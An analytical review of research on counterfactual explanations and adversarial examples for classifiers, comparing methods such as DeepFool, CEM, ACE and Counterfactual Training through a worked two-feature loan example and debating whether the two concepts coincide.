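For logistic regression, though, the theory predicts a correlation of 1 between the gradient-based methods, since every change is a multiple of w. The reported values are 0.88 to 0.95, no higher on the whole than for the networks. Limits on the features could explain some of the difference. The researchers coded each category as 0 or 1, so many features started at a limit, and a method that respects the limits cannot move them past it, even if w points that way. The Adam optimiser could also contribute, because its early steps are about equally long in every feature, whatever the weights,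 and a search that stops soon after the decision changes may keep some of that pattern.

In the experiments, the two latent-code methods used the same autoencoder and nearly the same random search, so comparing them comes close to running one algorithm twice. This makes their correlations of 0.90 to 1.00 less surprising. Their shared handling of categorical features may also have raised the correlations. *TABCF* (2024), which proposes a rival method, reports that rounding these features, as C-CHVAE does, biases which types of feature change, and two methods with the same bias will tend to agree.

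A rank correlation ignores length, so the researchers also counted how often two methods returned nearly the same point. Two points matched if their root-mean-square difference per feature was below 0.02, 0.05 or 0.1, with all features scaled from 0 to 1. The paper shows the match rates only in a bar chart, without numbers. Wachter and colleagues' method matched DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack more often at the strict thresholds. C-CHVAE matched the natural adversarial examples more often than it matched the gradient-based attacks, and some mixed pairs never matched.

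The loosest threshold, 0.1, is too loose to show that the two methods are equivalent. In the two-feature example, it allows two points to be 0.14 apart, when the distance to the boundary is only 0.2. The point halfway to the boundary would therefore match DeepFool's output, even though the bank refuses it. For anyone who starts within 0.14 of the boundary, the unchanged input would match too. The allowed distance grows with the square root of the number of features and reaches 0.4 with sixteen. Without knowing how often the unchanged input would match, it is hard to judge the bars at 0.1. Matches at the strict threshold of 0.02 are better evidence.

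### What the design leaves out

Pawelczyk and colleagues made the comparison fair by using the same L2 distance for every method and letting every feature change. This isolates the algorithms, but it also removes most of what designers add to explanation methods.

In the previous section, the MADs of x₁ and x₂ were 0.2 and 0.1. Under Wachter and colleagues' preferred distance, L1 with each feature's change divided by its MAD, reaching the nearest accepted point required raising x₁ alone by 1/3. DeepFool's change is still (0.12, 0.16). The two resulting points are 0.27 apart, which is further than the 0.2 that DeepFool moves the applicant. DeepFool also changes x₂ more than x₁, while the MAD-weighted distance leaves x₂ unchanged.

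When each change is divided by its MAD, the solution no longer runs along w. Even with a squared L2 distance, the shortest change becomes (0.231, 0.077). Pawelczyk and colleagues argue that their theorems can include the MAD because it does not depend on the perturbation. They can, but the solution would then match an attack that used the same scaling, not DeepFool or the Carlini-Wagner attack in their usual form.

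Fixed features have a similar effect. Pawelczyk and colleagues say they can be handled by taking the gradient only over the features that can change. If savings cannot change, the counterfactual raises x₁ alone by 1/3. An attack limited to the same features would find the same point, but an attacker who can alter every feature has no reason to accept that limit. In the experiments on the Adult dataset, age, race and gender were free to change, so some of the matching "explanations" may have involved changing them.

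The result correctly shows that the two fields' algorithms agree when they use the same distance and are allowed the same changes to features. But it leaves open how often the explanations a bank would actually issue coincide with the adversarial examples an attacker would use, and the two-feature example suggests that the choice of distance alone can make them differ.

### Later uses of the result

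*Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse under Fixed LLM Budgets* (2026) interprets the theorems as showing equivalence only in particular settings, such as limiting cases. It warns that a search driven only by closeness may cross the boundary by exploiting a weakness in the model instead of finding a realistic change. Adding a reward for diversity, as DiCE does, doesn't necessarily prevent this if closeness still dominates the objective.

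*Counterfactual Training* (2026) uses this similarity by generating counterfactuals while a model trains and reusing some of them as adversarial examples. It chooses the most strongly perturbed ones that still satisfy a condition meant to keep the change small, and misclassification is not a criterion. Training on them made the model more robust to attack and its counterfactuals more plausible, and finding the adversarial examples took almost no extra computation.

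## Whether a counterfactual explanation is an adversarial example

Counterfactual methods and attacks often return nearly the same point when they use the same distance and may change the same features. This suggests that counterfactuals and adversarial examples might be one thing under two names. The argument has three steps:

1. Counterfactuals and adversarial examples are both solutions of one objective.
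2. Solutions of one objective are one kind of thing.
3. So counterfactuals and adversarial examples are one kind of thing.

The earlier sections support step 1 if the loss and the distance count as settings of a single objective, but the argument fails at step 2.

### The case for treating them as the same

Wachter and colleagues call the perturbations that DeepFool looks for "a counterfactual by a different name", because finding the closest possible world with a different classification is the same task "under the right choice of distance function". But they add that attacks do not use the right distances, and that the altered images seem to lie slightly outside the "space of real-images". So they think the two problems are the same, but that the way attacks solve them explains little.

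Wachter and colleagues' account of explanation supports identifying counterfactual explanations with adversarial examples more strongly than these remarks do. They take it from the philosophy of knowledge, where "if q were false, S would not believe p" explains why S believes p. Their example is someone who trusts a person for being a Capricorn. This correctly explains the belief, even though the belief is silly. In the same way, a statement about what would have changed a classifier's output explains that output whether or not the classifier is right. If a network reads a slightly altered image of a 3 as an 8, then it would have answered "8" for the original image had the altered pixels been different in that way, and their definition does not exclude that statement.

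Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent. They write both searches as the same constrained problem: minimise the distance between the original input x and x', subject to the classifier giving x' a target class other than the original one. They argue that replacing the L2 distance with L1 does not fundamentally change the method. Yet the same calculation gives useful advice about a loan and a baffling result about an image, a puzzle they call the explanatory divide. They attribute the difference to the features. Income and grades mean something to the person who receives the explanation, but the redness of one pixel doesn't help anyone understand why a network classified an image as a building.

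This is the best version of the argument because it accounts for the obvious difference between the two cases without giving up the claim that they are the same. It still has a gap, because Browne and Swift describe adversarial examples as inputs that the network misclassifies, but their formula requires only that the class changes.

### A classifier that makes no mistakes

Freiesleben tests step 2 with an imaginary image classifier that gives the true label to every input that has one. Given a picture of a 3, a search for the closest image in another class might return a 9 that looks much like the 3. This 9 is a counterfactual because it shows what would have to change in the picture for the classifier to output "9". But it isn't an adversarial example, because it really is a 9 and the classifier labels it correctly. This classifier has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples, so the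 two are not the same in general.

Solutions to the same problem can differ in any property that the problem doesn't constrain. For example, the equation x² = 9 doesn't constrain the sign of x, so both 3 and −3 solve it.

The closest image in another class may well lie near the decision boundary, where people could disagree about whether they see a 3 or a 9. The example still holds in that case, because Freiesleben's classifier only has to be right where a true label exists and can put an ambiguous image in either class without making an error.

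A better defence of the identity is that the thought experiment is circular. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' definition does not depend on the correct label, so under it the change from the 3 to the 9 is adversarial even though the classifier is right both times, and the identity holds.

Under the broader definition, every input to every classifier that uses more than one label has an adversarial perturbation, so having one no longer indicates a fault. The length of the perturbation can still be informative, and DeepFool was designed to measure it. Someone who wants to know whether an attacker can fool a system needs the narrower definition, which NIST's glossary also uses. The broader one makes counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples identical by choice of words, so nothing about deception follows from their being identical.

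### The true label is missing from the objective

Neither the misclassification loss nor the distance depends on the true label of the changed input, so the objective has the same value whether the new output is right or wrong.

With two classes, every successful search reverses the classifier's answer. Whether the new answer is wrong depends on whether the old answer was right and whether the change altered the input's true class, neither of which is part of the objective.

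| Original answer | True label after the change | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Same as before | Wrong |
| Right | Different | Right |
| Wrong | Same as before | Right |
| Wrong | Different | Wrong |

A typical adversarial example belongs in the first row, and a rejected applicant who raises her income and becomes a good borrower belongs in the second.

The two-feature example shows how one solution can belong in either row. The shortest change, enlarged by DeepFool's 2%, takes the applicant to (0.3224, 0.4632), where the bank accepts her. Suppose that x₁ is income and x₂ is savings, and consider two possible populations of borrowers:

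- In population A, people repay exactly when the bank's score is positive. Refusing her was right, and accepting her at the new point is right too.
- In population B, savings make no difference and people repay exactly when x₁ is above 0.5. Refusing her was right, but accepting her at the new point is an error.

The classifier, the objective and the solution are the same in both populations. The solution is a counterfactual in both, but the bank has made a mistake only in population B.

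With more than two classes, a change in the true label doesn't guarantee that the classifier's new label is correct. Someone could alter a 3 until people read it as an 8 but the classifier labels it a 5.

Attack techniques can also find changes that make the model's new decision correct. *ATEX-CF* (Zhang, Khan and colleagues, 2026) explains the decisions of networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as loan applicants linked to each other. In its example, an applicant should get a loan if her income is above 5 and she has more than 3 connections. She has an income of 6 and exactly 3 connections, so the model rejects her. Counterfactual methods for graphs have mostly deleted connections, which cannot help her. Attacks on graphs often add them, and with one more connection she meets the rule and the model accepts her.

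That acceptance is correct under the stated rule, because the applicant now has 4 connections. It would still count as a successful attack under the formula that Zhang, Khan and colleagues give, because that formula measures error against the label she had before the change.

### Why image changes tend to be errors

People supply the true label of an image by looking at it, so a change nobody can see leaves that label the same. If such a change makes a model reclassify an image it had classified correctly, the new classification is wrong. Researchers could therefore call Szegedy and colleagues' altered digits misclassified without asking anyone to label them again.

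Freiesleben explains why such changes are easy to find. The training images cover only a tiny part of the space of possible images. Near any photograph there are many images unlike those used in training, and the classifier is unreliable on them. Training images from different classes also lie far apart. A search for the closest image that the classifier assigns to another class is therefore likely to end at one of these unfamiliar images, which still shows the original object.

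The answers here are nearly always wrong because the search accepts only those that differ from the original answer, which is still true. If they were merely unreliable, some would be right by luck.

Larger changes to an image can alter its correct label. Freiesleben reproduces digits from a counterfactual method in which the lower-left line makes the difference between a 6 and a 5. People can see that change, and engineers can learn from it that the network relies on a sensible part of the digit. An adversarial image shown beside them has scattered dots around a 0, which cause a network to classify it as a 5.

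A loan application differs because its true label is whether the applicant will repay, and the suggested change may affect that. In Wachter and colleagues' example, the applicant would need an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 to get the loan. The extra income may really make the applicant able to repay.

Freiesleben gives three further reasons why counterfactuals for tabular data are misclassified less often than those for images. The models tend to be more reliable on unfamiliar inputs, partly because their designers can build in background knowledge. The features depend on each other in simpler ways, and changing only a few of them often preserves those dependencies. Many methods also add constraints that keep the result close to realistic data. These reasons are plausible, but Freiesleben does not measure how often the solutions are misclassified for either kind of data. A loan model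 that relies on an irrelevant feature can also misclassify inputs as easily as an image classifier can.

### Freiesleben's definitions

Freiesleben builds the true label into the definitions. For a fixed model f, input x and distance d:

| Term | Condition on x' |
|---|---|
| Alternative | f(x') ≠ f(x) |
| ε-alternative | f(x') ≠ f(x) and d(x', x) < ε |
| Counterfactual | d(x', x) is minimal, subject to f(x') ≠ f(x) |
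| Adversarial | x' is an ε-alternative, and f(x') differs from the true label of x' |

The limit ε is the farthest the attacker is willing to move the input. All four terms refer to inputs. A counterfactual explanation presents a counterfactual in a form a person can understand, and an adversarial example depicts an adversarial.

In the two-feature example, with L2 distance and ε = 0.3, three accepted points show how the terms combine. The first is only approximately a counterfactual because of the 2% enlargement.

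| Point | Distance from the applicant | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3224, 0.4632) | 0.204 | Counterfactual | Counterfactual and adversarial |
| (0.4, 0.5) | 0.283 | ε-alternative only | Adversarial |
| (0.6, 0.6) | 0.5 | Alternative only | Alternative only |

Neither category contains the other. The first point in population A is a counterfactual but not adversarial, and the second point in population B is adversarial but not a counterfactual. *Counterfactual Training* summarises Freiesleben as saying that adversarial examples are the counterfactuals that the model misclassifies. That is true only if counterfactuals don't have to be as close as possible to the original input.

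This requirement is Freiesleben's second criterion. Suppose the loan form also records gender, and the model ignores it. Raising income by 0.12 and savings by 0.16 gets the applicant to the boundary, whether or not her gender is changed too. If the bank's explanation included the change of gender, she would reasonably think that her gender had counted against her. An attacker would not mind the unnecessary change, as long as it didn't give the attack away.

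Freiesleben says that without maximal closeness, a counterfactual shows only what would be sufficient for a different decision, not what would be necessary. "Necessary" has to be meant in the fairly weak sense that no part of a particular combination of changes can be left out. The combined change to income and savings meets this condition, since the score is −0.64 with only the income change and −0.36 with only the savings change. Neither change is necessary for acceptance in general, because raising savings alone by 0.25 also works.

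A closest point is guaranteed to contain no pointless changes only if every changed feature adds to the distance. L∞ does not meet that condition. If income and savings both rise by 1/7, an irrelevant third feature can also change by up to 1/7 without increasing the distance.

The requirement also means that a counterfactual may not exist even when an alternative does, contrary to what Freiesleben says. The two-feature example has no closest accepted point, because a score of exactly zero is not enough for acceptance. Rounding the features to a grid, as computers do, removes the problem.

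A more practical objection is that the criterion doesn't match what the two fields do. DeepFool searches for the smallest perturbation, while Wachter and colleagues say that several diverse counterfactuals may help a person more than the closest one. Freiesleben accepts that explanations based on more distant points can be relevant and treats closeness as less important than misclassification.

### Invented pets, missing labels and corrected mistakes

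Freiesleben describes a simple loan classifier that uses salary and number of pets. It narrowly rejects an applicant with one pet and a salary of €28,000. She would be approved if she earned €1,000 more or had two more pets, and the bank is unlikely to check how many pets she has. The question is whether an application that falsely claims two more pets is an adversarial example.

That depends on whether the number of pets helps predict repayment. If it doesn't, a form with three pets should get the same decision as a form with one, so approving it is an error even if the pets are real. But if people with this salary and three pets usually do repay, perhaps because only people with money to spare keep that many, approving the form is right for an honest applicant. Freiesleben's definition attaches the true label to the input, so the form isn't adversarial even when the applicant lied about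 the pets to get the loan.

The lie counts as an attack only if the true label belongs to the applicant rather than the form. Freiesleben distinguishes changes to a model's input from changes in the world, and notes that advice about the first may not work for the second. For example, if an applicant spends five years raising her salary, the bank may then refuse her because of her age. But the definition of an adversarial example doesn't include this distinction, and the pets case suggests that it should.

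Some inputs have no true label. Freiesleben's examples are a person with a negative number of pets, which is meaningless, and a person with five million, which is merely unrealistic. An input is adversarial only if the model's label for it differs from the true label, so neither of these inputs can be adversarial. This is reasonable for images of random noise, which have no correct label. It is less convincing for loan applications, because an applicant who got a loan by claiming five million pets would have fooled the bank.

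Anyone can check a prediction that an image shows a tennis ball, but Browne and Swift hold that a decision to refuse a loan has no ground truth outside the decision itself. If so, no change to a loan application could be adversarial in Freiesleben's sense.

This goes too far, since the decision determines whether the applicant gets the money but not whether she would have repaid it. It does identify a practical difficulty, though, because the bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

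Even if a bank knew each applicant's exact probability of repaying, we would still have to choose what counts as the true label. Suppose the bank has these probabilities and accepts anyone more likely than not to repay. Applicants just past the boundary repay about half the time, so about half of the closest counterfactuals are errors if the true label is what each person eventually does, but none are if it is the more likely outcome.

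Freiesleben acknowledges that true labels are often expensive or unknown, and suggests using causal knowledge instead. An adversarial example would then be a small change to a causally irrelevant feature that affects the prediction. This definition would cover the pets example even if no one knows whether the applicant would repay. But it requires at least a partial causal model of lending, which is hard to get, and Freiesleben doubts that causal models are the right way to describe individual pixels.

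The last difficult case, shown in the third row of the earlier table, is an original input that the classifier already gets wrong. For example, a bank refuses a reliable borrower, then accepts her after a small change to her application that leaves her just as reliable. Under Freiesleben's definition, the new input is not adversarial, which seems right because the change corrected an error. The new input is still a counterfactual, and it could help her contest the decision. Similarly, someone who rewords a legitimate email to get it past a spam filter uses a spammer's technique, but the filter then classifies the email correctly.

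### Other places to draw the line

Verma and colleagues say the terms "counterfactual explanation" and "adversarial example" are not interchangeable because people want different things from the results. Attackers want changes that nobody notices, and often want to move the input far past the decision boundary to get a confident error. People who need explanations want few changes, realistic inputs and advice they can follow.

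Freiesleben replies that these aims belong to the user. In another of the paper's examples, a postal service pays senders €5 for every letter that its digit reader misdirects. An attacker looks for digits the reader gets wrong to collect the money, and the service could look for the same digits to fix the reader. Likewise, a bank might truthfully tell an applicant that two more pets would have got her the loan, and she might then lie about them. The explanation has become a means of attack although its numbers haven't changed, so aims are a good way to classify uses of an input but can't settle what kind of thing the input is.

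Wachter and colleagues' objection to the distances that attacks use also fails, because a poorly chosen distance still gives a counterfactual under that distance, only a less relevant one.

The number of features changed does not separate explanations from attacks either, because some attacks alter a single pixel. In most of the cases Browne and Swift cite, changing one pixel was enough to push an image into at least one wrong class. Such a change is sparse and visible, but it explains nothing. Verma and colleagues, who contrast sparse explanations with attacks that change many features, also mention single-pixel attacks as an exception.

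Imperceptibility matters in images because it is good evidence that a change has left the true label the same. In a table, no change is literally invisible, so people who design attacks on tables need another standard. Freiesleben cites researchers who asked experts which features they considered irrelevant to the decision, then concentrated the changes in those features. Such changes are also unlikely to affect the true label.

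Wachter and colleagues also propose a distinction based on realism, because a counterfactual should describe a possible world and altered images seem not to. Browne and Swift answer that attackers have printed adversarial images, photographed them with poor cameras and still fooled classifiers, and that manipulated images are common in daily life. This shows that such images can exist, but Wachter and colleagues were concerned that they are unlike natural images, and Browne and Swift concede that such specific noise is unlikely to arise by chance.

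Realism does not distinguish counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples, because either can be realistic or unrealistic. Wachter and colleagues' search returned an unrealistic grade-point average of 8.4 under one distance measure, and they still called the result a counterfactual. Freiesleben argues that the dangerous adversarial examples are realistic inputs missing from the training data.

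The last possible difference is the number and meaning of the features. Counterfactual explanations usually involve a few meaningful quantities, while adversarial examples involve thousands of pixels. Freiesleben objects that researchers in each field increasingly work on the other field's data. Some researchers now attack credit models, and others explain image classifiers with counterfactuals. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) uses an adversarial method to produce explanations for images.

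Browne and Swift could accept all this, because their claim is about meaning more than dimension. They suggest that an image explanation might work if it referred to parts of the network that people understand. For instance, the explanation could be that the network would have answered "car" instead of "building" if a neuron that responds to hubcaps had been more active. They admit that this is mostly infeasible, since many neurons have no clear meaning, and one that researchers examined responded to cats, foxes and cars.

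Whether the changed features mean something to a person is independent of whether the model misclassifies the changed input. The invented pets are easy to understand, but the bank may be wrong to accept them. Visibly changing a 6 into a 5 alters pixels that mean nothing individually, and the classifier may be right about the result. Browne and Swift give a good account of when a counterfactual explains something to a person, which in Freiesleben's terms is a question about how the counterfactual is presented. Determining whether the model is wrong about the changed input requires the true label.

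### Drawing the line at the size of the change

*Counterfactual Training* explicitly departs from Freiesleben's misclassification criterion and follows the older description of an adversarial perturbation as imperceptible and non-random. A point from its counterfactual search can serve as an adversarial example if each feature changes by less than a limit ε.

The size rule doesn't require the model's answer to change. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the search in the two-feature example moves along the gradient in small steps. The search can get close to a change of (0.075, 0.1), where the score is −0.375. The bank still refuses the applicant there, so the point isn't even an alternative in Freiesleben's terms, but the rule counts it as an adversarial example.

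That is acceptable for training, because a small change that makes the model less sure of the right answer is useful even if the model's answer stays the same. The training loss also needs a label for the changed input, and the method uses the original one. This assumes that a change smaller than ε doesn't alter the correct label. The assumption is safe for images if ε is suitably small. For loans, it depends on the feature. Even a modest rise in income might turn a bad risk into a good one, and training on the old label would then teach the model to refuse someone it should accept.

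## Changing the objective so that its solutions explain

For an ordinary image classifier, minimising the penalised objective usually adds faint noise to the image. The classifier's answer changes, but a person comparing the two images sees no difference and learns nothing about the decision. In *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023) conclude that attacks on such classifiers cannot serve directly as explanations. Researchers have responded by adding terms to the objective, restricting the search and training the classifier differently.

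### An autoencoder term

Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, added one term to an attack objective. The term is the reconstruction error of an autoencoder. An autoencoder trained on digits reconstructs digits well and unfamiliar images badly, so this error roughly measures how far an image lies from the data manifold, the region of realistic inputs. Their contrastive explanation method (CEM) minimises

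c · f(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x + δ − AE(x + δ)‖₂²,

where AE(x + δ) is the reconstruction. The loss f is an untargeted margin loss, which rewards a change of class. The next two terms are EAD's distance, which keeps the change small and confined to few pixels. The last term penalises images that the autoencoder reconstructs badly.

CEM also lets the search add to the image but not remove anything from it, so the result shows what is missing. For example, a 3 would become a 5 if it had a short horizontal line at the top.

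The two-feature example shows what the new term does. Suppose again that real applicants all lie on the line x₂ = 0.25 + x₁/4, and that the autoencoder moves every point to the nearest point on that line. With β = 0 and c large enough, the solutions are:

| γ | Change (δ₁, δ₂) | L2 length | Distance from the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.120, 0.160) | 0.200 | 0.126 |
| 1 | (0.169, 0.123) | 0.209 | 0.079 |
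| 100 | (0.248, 0.064) | 0.256 | 0.002 |

As γ grows, the change approaches (0.25, 0.0625), which moves the input to the nearest accepted point on the line. C-CHVAE would find the same point by searching only among realistic inputs.

Dhurandhar and colleagues ran CEM on handwritten digits without the autoencoder term (γ = 0) and with it (γ = 100). With the term, the added strokes were thicker and easier to recognise, such as the line that turns a 4 into a 9. They show this in examples but do not measure it. They also asked experts to judge explanations for 45 invoices that a network had rated for fraud risk, and the experts accepted 94.7% of the statements about what was missing. This test provides no evidence for the autoencoder term, because they left it out when every allowed combination of invoice features seemed reasonable.

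### A prototype term

An image can have a low reconstruction error without looking like its new class. Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, show a 5 that CEM's objective altered until the classifier read it as a 3, although it still looked like a 5. The autoencoder term allows this because it covers all ten digits together. They therefore added a term that pulls the image towards typical members of another class:

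1. Use the classifier to label a sample of training images.
2. Use the autoencoder's encoder to turn each image into a latent code.
3. For each class other than the original, average the K codes nearest to the original image's code. This average is the class's prototype.
4. Choose the class whose prototype is nearest, and penalise the distance to it.

The full objective is

c · f(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x + δ − AE(x + δ)‖₂² + θ‖ENC(x + δ) − prototype‖₂²,

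where ENC(x + δ) is the code of the changed image.

Van Looveren and Klaise compared six versions of this objective on handwritten digits with K = 5, generating 1,500 counterfactuals for each version. To measure realism, they trained a separate autoencoder on each class. Their score, IM1, is the counterfactual's reconstruction error under the new class's autoencoder divided by its error under the original class's autoencoder. A lower score is better, and a score below 1 means the image fits the new class better than the original.

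| Terms used besides the distance | Seconds | Gradient steps | IM1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss | 13.06 | 5,158 | 1.56 |
| Prediction loss, autoencoder | 8.40 | 2,380 | 1.36 |
| Prediction loss, prototype | 3.06 | 835 | 1.16 |
| Prediction loss, autoencoder, prototype | 2.31 | 497 | 1.21 |
| Prototype | 1.93 | 777 | 1.10 |
| Autoencoder, prototype | 4.01 | 1,116 | 1.19 |

The prototype term improves IM1 more than the autoencoder term does, and using both is slightly worse than using the prototype term alone. But even the best average is above 1, so by this measure the altered digits still fit their original class slightly better than their new one. On a table of breast-cancer measurements, the prototype term lowered IM1 from 2.07 to 0.94, though that test had only 19 cases.

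The speed-up may be partly due to a weak baseline. The prediction loss compares probabilities instead of logits, and Carlini and Wagner's attack often failed with such a loss. Van Looveren and Klaise say that the version with only this loss spent most of its time searching for a suitable c.

The version with no prediction loss has the best IM1. In that version, the classifier labels the training images and determines when the search can stop, but its gradient no longer guides the change, which is awkward for a method meant to explain the classifier.

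### Attacking through a diffusion model

Replacing the distance with one that better matches human perception, such as LPIPS, is not enough on its own to make the solutions explain, because Rony and colleagues' attacks also succeeded with very small changes under LPIPS.

Most recent methods for images use a generative model. *LeapFactual* (2025) describes two ways to do this, placing the generator in front of the classifier or training the generator on the classifier's outputs. The generator is now usually a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images in many small steps. It can turn pure noise into a new image, or a slightly noisy photograph into a similar, cleaner one.

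A classifier can guide this process by using its gradient to shift the diffusion model's noise estimate towards the target class at each step (*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, 2026). *FiRe* (2026) credits the DiME method with introducing this kind of guidance to counterfactual explanations.

Jeanneret and colleagues instead use the diffusion model as a filter between the image and the classifier. Their method, adversarial counterfactual explanations (ACE), minimises

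loss(F(x'), y') + λ · d(x', x),

where y' is the target class, F adds noise to the image and removes it again, and d is an L1 or L2 distance. The weight λ is on the distance. ACE works as follows:

1. Add a little noise to the current image. For small photographs of faces, this means 5 steps of a 50-step schedule.
2. Remove the noise, give the result to the classifier and compute the cross-entropy for the target class.
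3. Carry the gradient back through the denoising steps to the pixels, and take an attack step. Do this 50 times, with no fixed limit on the size of the change.
4. Mark the region where the result differs most from the original.
5. Add noise to the result and denoise it once more, restoring the original image outside the marked region at every step. The changed part then blends into the rest.

The filter removes faint adversarial noise before it can lower the loss, so the search has to find changes that the filter keeps. In the two-feature example, a perfect filter would move each point to the nearest point on the line of real applicants. Moving away from the line would then have no effect on the loss, so the search would reach the change (0.25, 0.0625), which the autoencoder term only approaches.

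The final denoising step is included because the filter also makes changes that are not needed to change the classifier's output. In photographs of faces, for example, the filter may alter the hairstyle when the target is a smile.

Jeanneret and colleagues tested ACE on a classifier that detects smiles. ACE with the L1 distance changed 2.94 facial attributes on average, according to a second network's count, while DiME changed 3.72. Jeanneret and colleagues say that ACE beats DiME on every measure for this dataset with either distance, but when the target was apparent age, ACE with L1 changed slightly more attributes than DiME (3.20 against 3.13).

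The filter is not limited to classifiers. *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025) adapts it to models that predict a number.

### Blocking changes to spurious features

The method in *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, called CECAS, builds on ACE. It addresses changes such as the dark patches that ACE put on some women's chins to make them look older. The paper attributes these patches to a correlation between beards and age among the men in the data. CECAS penalises changes to such "spurious factors", features that are correlated with the label but do not determine it:

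1. An autoencoder splits the classifier's internal features into a causal part and a spurious part.
2. An extra classifier learns to predict the label from the spurious part alone.
3. During the attack, a penalty discourages any change in the extra classifier's output.

The objective is loss(F(x'), y') + α · L(z, z'), where L measures the difference between z and z', the extra classifier's outputs for the original and changed images. A second attack with an L1 penalty finds the region to change, and a diffusion model restores the rest of the image.

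On larger face photographs, CECAS changed the smile classifier's answer for 97.85% of images, compared with 77.5% for ACE. For age, the figures were 96.15% and 63.45%. But Jeanneret and colleagues report that ACE succeeded at least 95% of the time on all their datasets, including this one, so the comparison may have used poor settings for ACE. They raised DiME's success rate on the same photographs from 41% to 97% by adjusting just one of its settings.

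CECAS also did better than ACE on three pairs of animal classes, such as sorrel horses and zebras, with success rates of 83% to 100% against 77% to 80%. All these rates are multiples of one thirtieth, so each pair may have had as few as 30 images.

As α increased, CECAS changed the classifier's answer less often. The researchers infer that many of the successes at low α relied on spurious shortcuts. Those shortcuts are useful information about the classifier, and a strong penalty hides them. If the age classifier treats a beard as a sign of age, the patches on women's chins showed a real flaw. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) gives a similar example, in which adding a beard changes a classifier's answer from "blond" to "non-blond". A method that blocks spurious changes could miss that effect.

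### Adding links to a graph

ATEX-CF, Zhang and colleagues' method for explaining decisions about the nodes of a graph, minimises

λ₁ · prediction loss + λ₂ · number of links changed + λ₃ · plausibility penalty.

The plausibility penalty rises when a change greatly alters how many links a node has or how densely its neighbours are linked to each other.

A large graph has too many possible new links to try them all, so ATEX-CF takes candidates for addition from an existing attack called GOttack. It takes candidates for deletion from the node's own neighbourhood. It gives each candidate a number between −1 (delete) and 1 (add) and adjusts these numbers by gradient descent. It then applies the strongest candidates that the budget allows and undoes any change that the new class does not depend on.

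Zhang and colleagues compared ATEX-CF with nine other methods on six datasets, usually allowing five changes. Its average rank over five measures was 2.40, and the next best was 4.67, though ranks do not show how large the differences were. Another experiment tested how much adding links helped. On a citation network, ATEX-CF changed the classifier's answer for 70% of nodes when each added or deleted link counted as 1 toward a limit of 20. When each added link counted as 21, which ruled out additions, the figure fell to 42%.

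They acknowledge that the plausibility penalty is generic and misses rules specific to a field, such as that an older paper cannot cite a newer one.

### Changing the classifier

Adversarial training teaches a classifier to give attacked inputs their original labels. Jeanneret and colleagues report that attacks on classifiers trained this way tend to produce changes that people can recognise. *Counterfactual Training* cites a 2020 study by Augustin, Meinke and Hein, which found that counterfactuals were more meaningful for more robust models.

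A possible reason can be seen in a linear classifier, where an attacker who can move every feature by ε can change the score by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Training against such attacks therefore favours small weights on features that contribute little to accuracy. The smallest L2 change that reaches the decision boundary is proportional to the weights, so this training concentrates the change on the features that contribute more.

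Adversarial training has two drawbacks as a source of explanations. First, according to Jeanneret and colleagues, it tends to lower accuracy on unaltered inputs, which is a serious problem in medicine. Second, the counterfactuals explain the retrained classifier, which may work differently from the one already in use.

*Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) keeps the original classifier but uses a second, robust model to regularise the classifier's gradient. In a user study, people found the features it produced more meaningful than those from two earlier methods. But the images depend on the robust model and the diffusion model as well as the classifier. In *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, Luu, Le and colleagues (2025) do without the robust model. They use visual explanations of the classifier to find the region that matters,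 and prune the adversarial gradient.

*Counterfactual Training* tests more directly whether robustness makes counterfactuals more realistic. During training, it repeatedly searches for counterfactuals of the current model and minimises

loss(x, y) + λ₁[z(x_c) − z(x⁺)] + λ₂ · loss(x_a, y) + λ₃[z(x_c)² + z(x⁺)²].

Here z is the logit of the target class and x⁺ is a real member of that class. The input x_c is a finished counterfactual, and x_a is an unfinished one from the same search, still close to the original input. The λ₁ term raises the target logit for real members and lowers it for counterfactuals. These two effects balance once the counterfactuals resemble real members. The λ₂ term is adversarial training, and the λ₃ term keeps the logits from growing too large.

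The researchers compared this method with ordinary training on nine datasets, six of which are shown in the table. Implausibility is the average L1 distance from a counterfactual to real members of the target class. Cost is how far a person's features would have to move when some of them, such as age, cannot change. The last column shows how many searches reached the target class, first with ordinary training and then with the new method.

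| Data | Implausibility | Cost | Searches that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentric circles | −59% | −43% | 51% → 100% |
| Adult | −0.2% (not significant) | −4% (not significant) | 99% → 68% |
| California housing | −11% | −44% | 100% → 100% |
| Credit-card default | −10% | +18% | 100% → 72% |
| Give Me Some Credit | −11% | −66% | 100% → 94% |
| Handwritten digits | −6% | +35% | 100% → 100% |

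The gains on real data are modest. The first two measures cover only successful searches, so some of the improvement on credit-card default may come from excluding harder cases. The researchers say that lower success rates are an expected result of removing implausible solutions, and that longer searches can raise them.

The gain in robustness cost little accuracy on unaltered data, except on Give Me Some Credit, where that accuracy fell substantially.

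The researchers also trained models with only some of the extra terms. Adversarial training alone reduced implausibility more often than it increased it, and the reductions were substantial on the real tables. In the full method, most of the gain came from the λ₁ term, which had twice the weight. Robustness therefore often seems to make counterfactuals more realistic, but not reliably. The only images tested were handwritten digits, so the results provide little evidence about photographs.

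### The faithfulness objection

A realistic counterfactual made with a generative model may show what is plausible under that model rather than what the classifier relies on. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object that methods of this kind explain one black box with another. When the generator draws a tumour, the viewer cannot tell how much of the picture comes from the classifier and how much from the scans used to train the generator.

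The two-feature example has the same problem. The classifier gives x₂ more weight than x₁, but the realistic change mainly moves x₁, because real applicants differ mostly in x₁. An applicant who used the explanation to judge which feature matters more to the bank would choose the wrong one.

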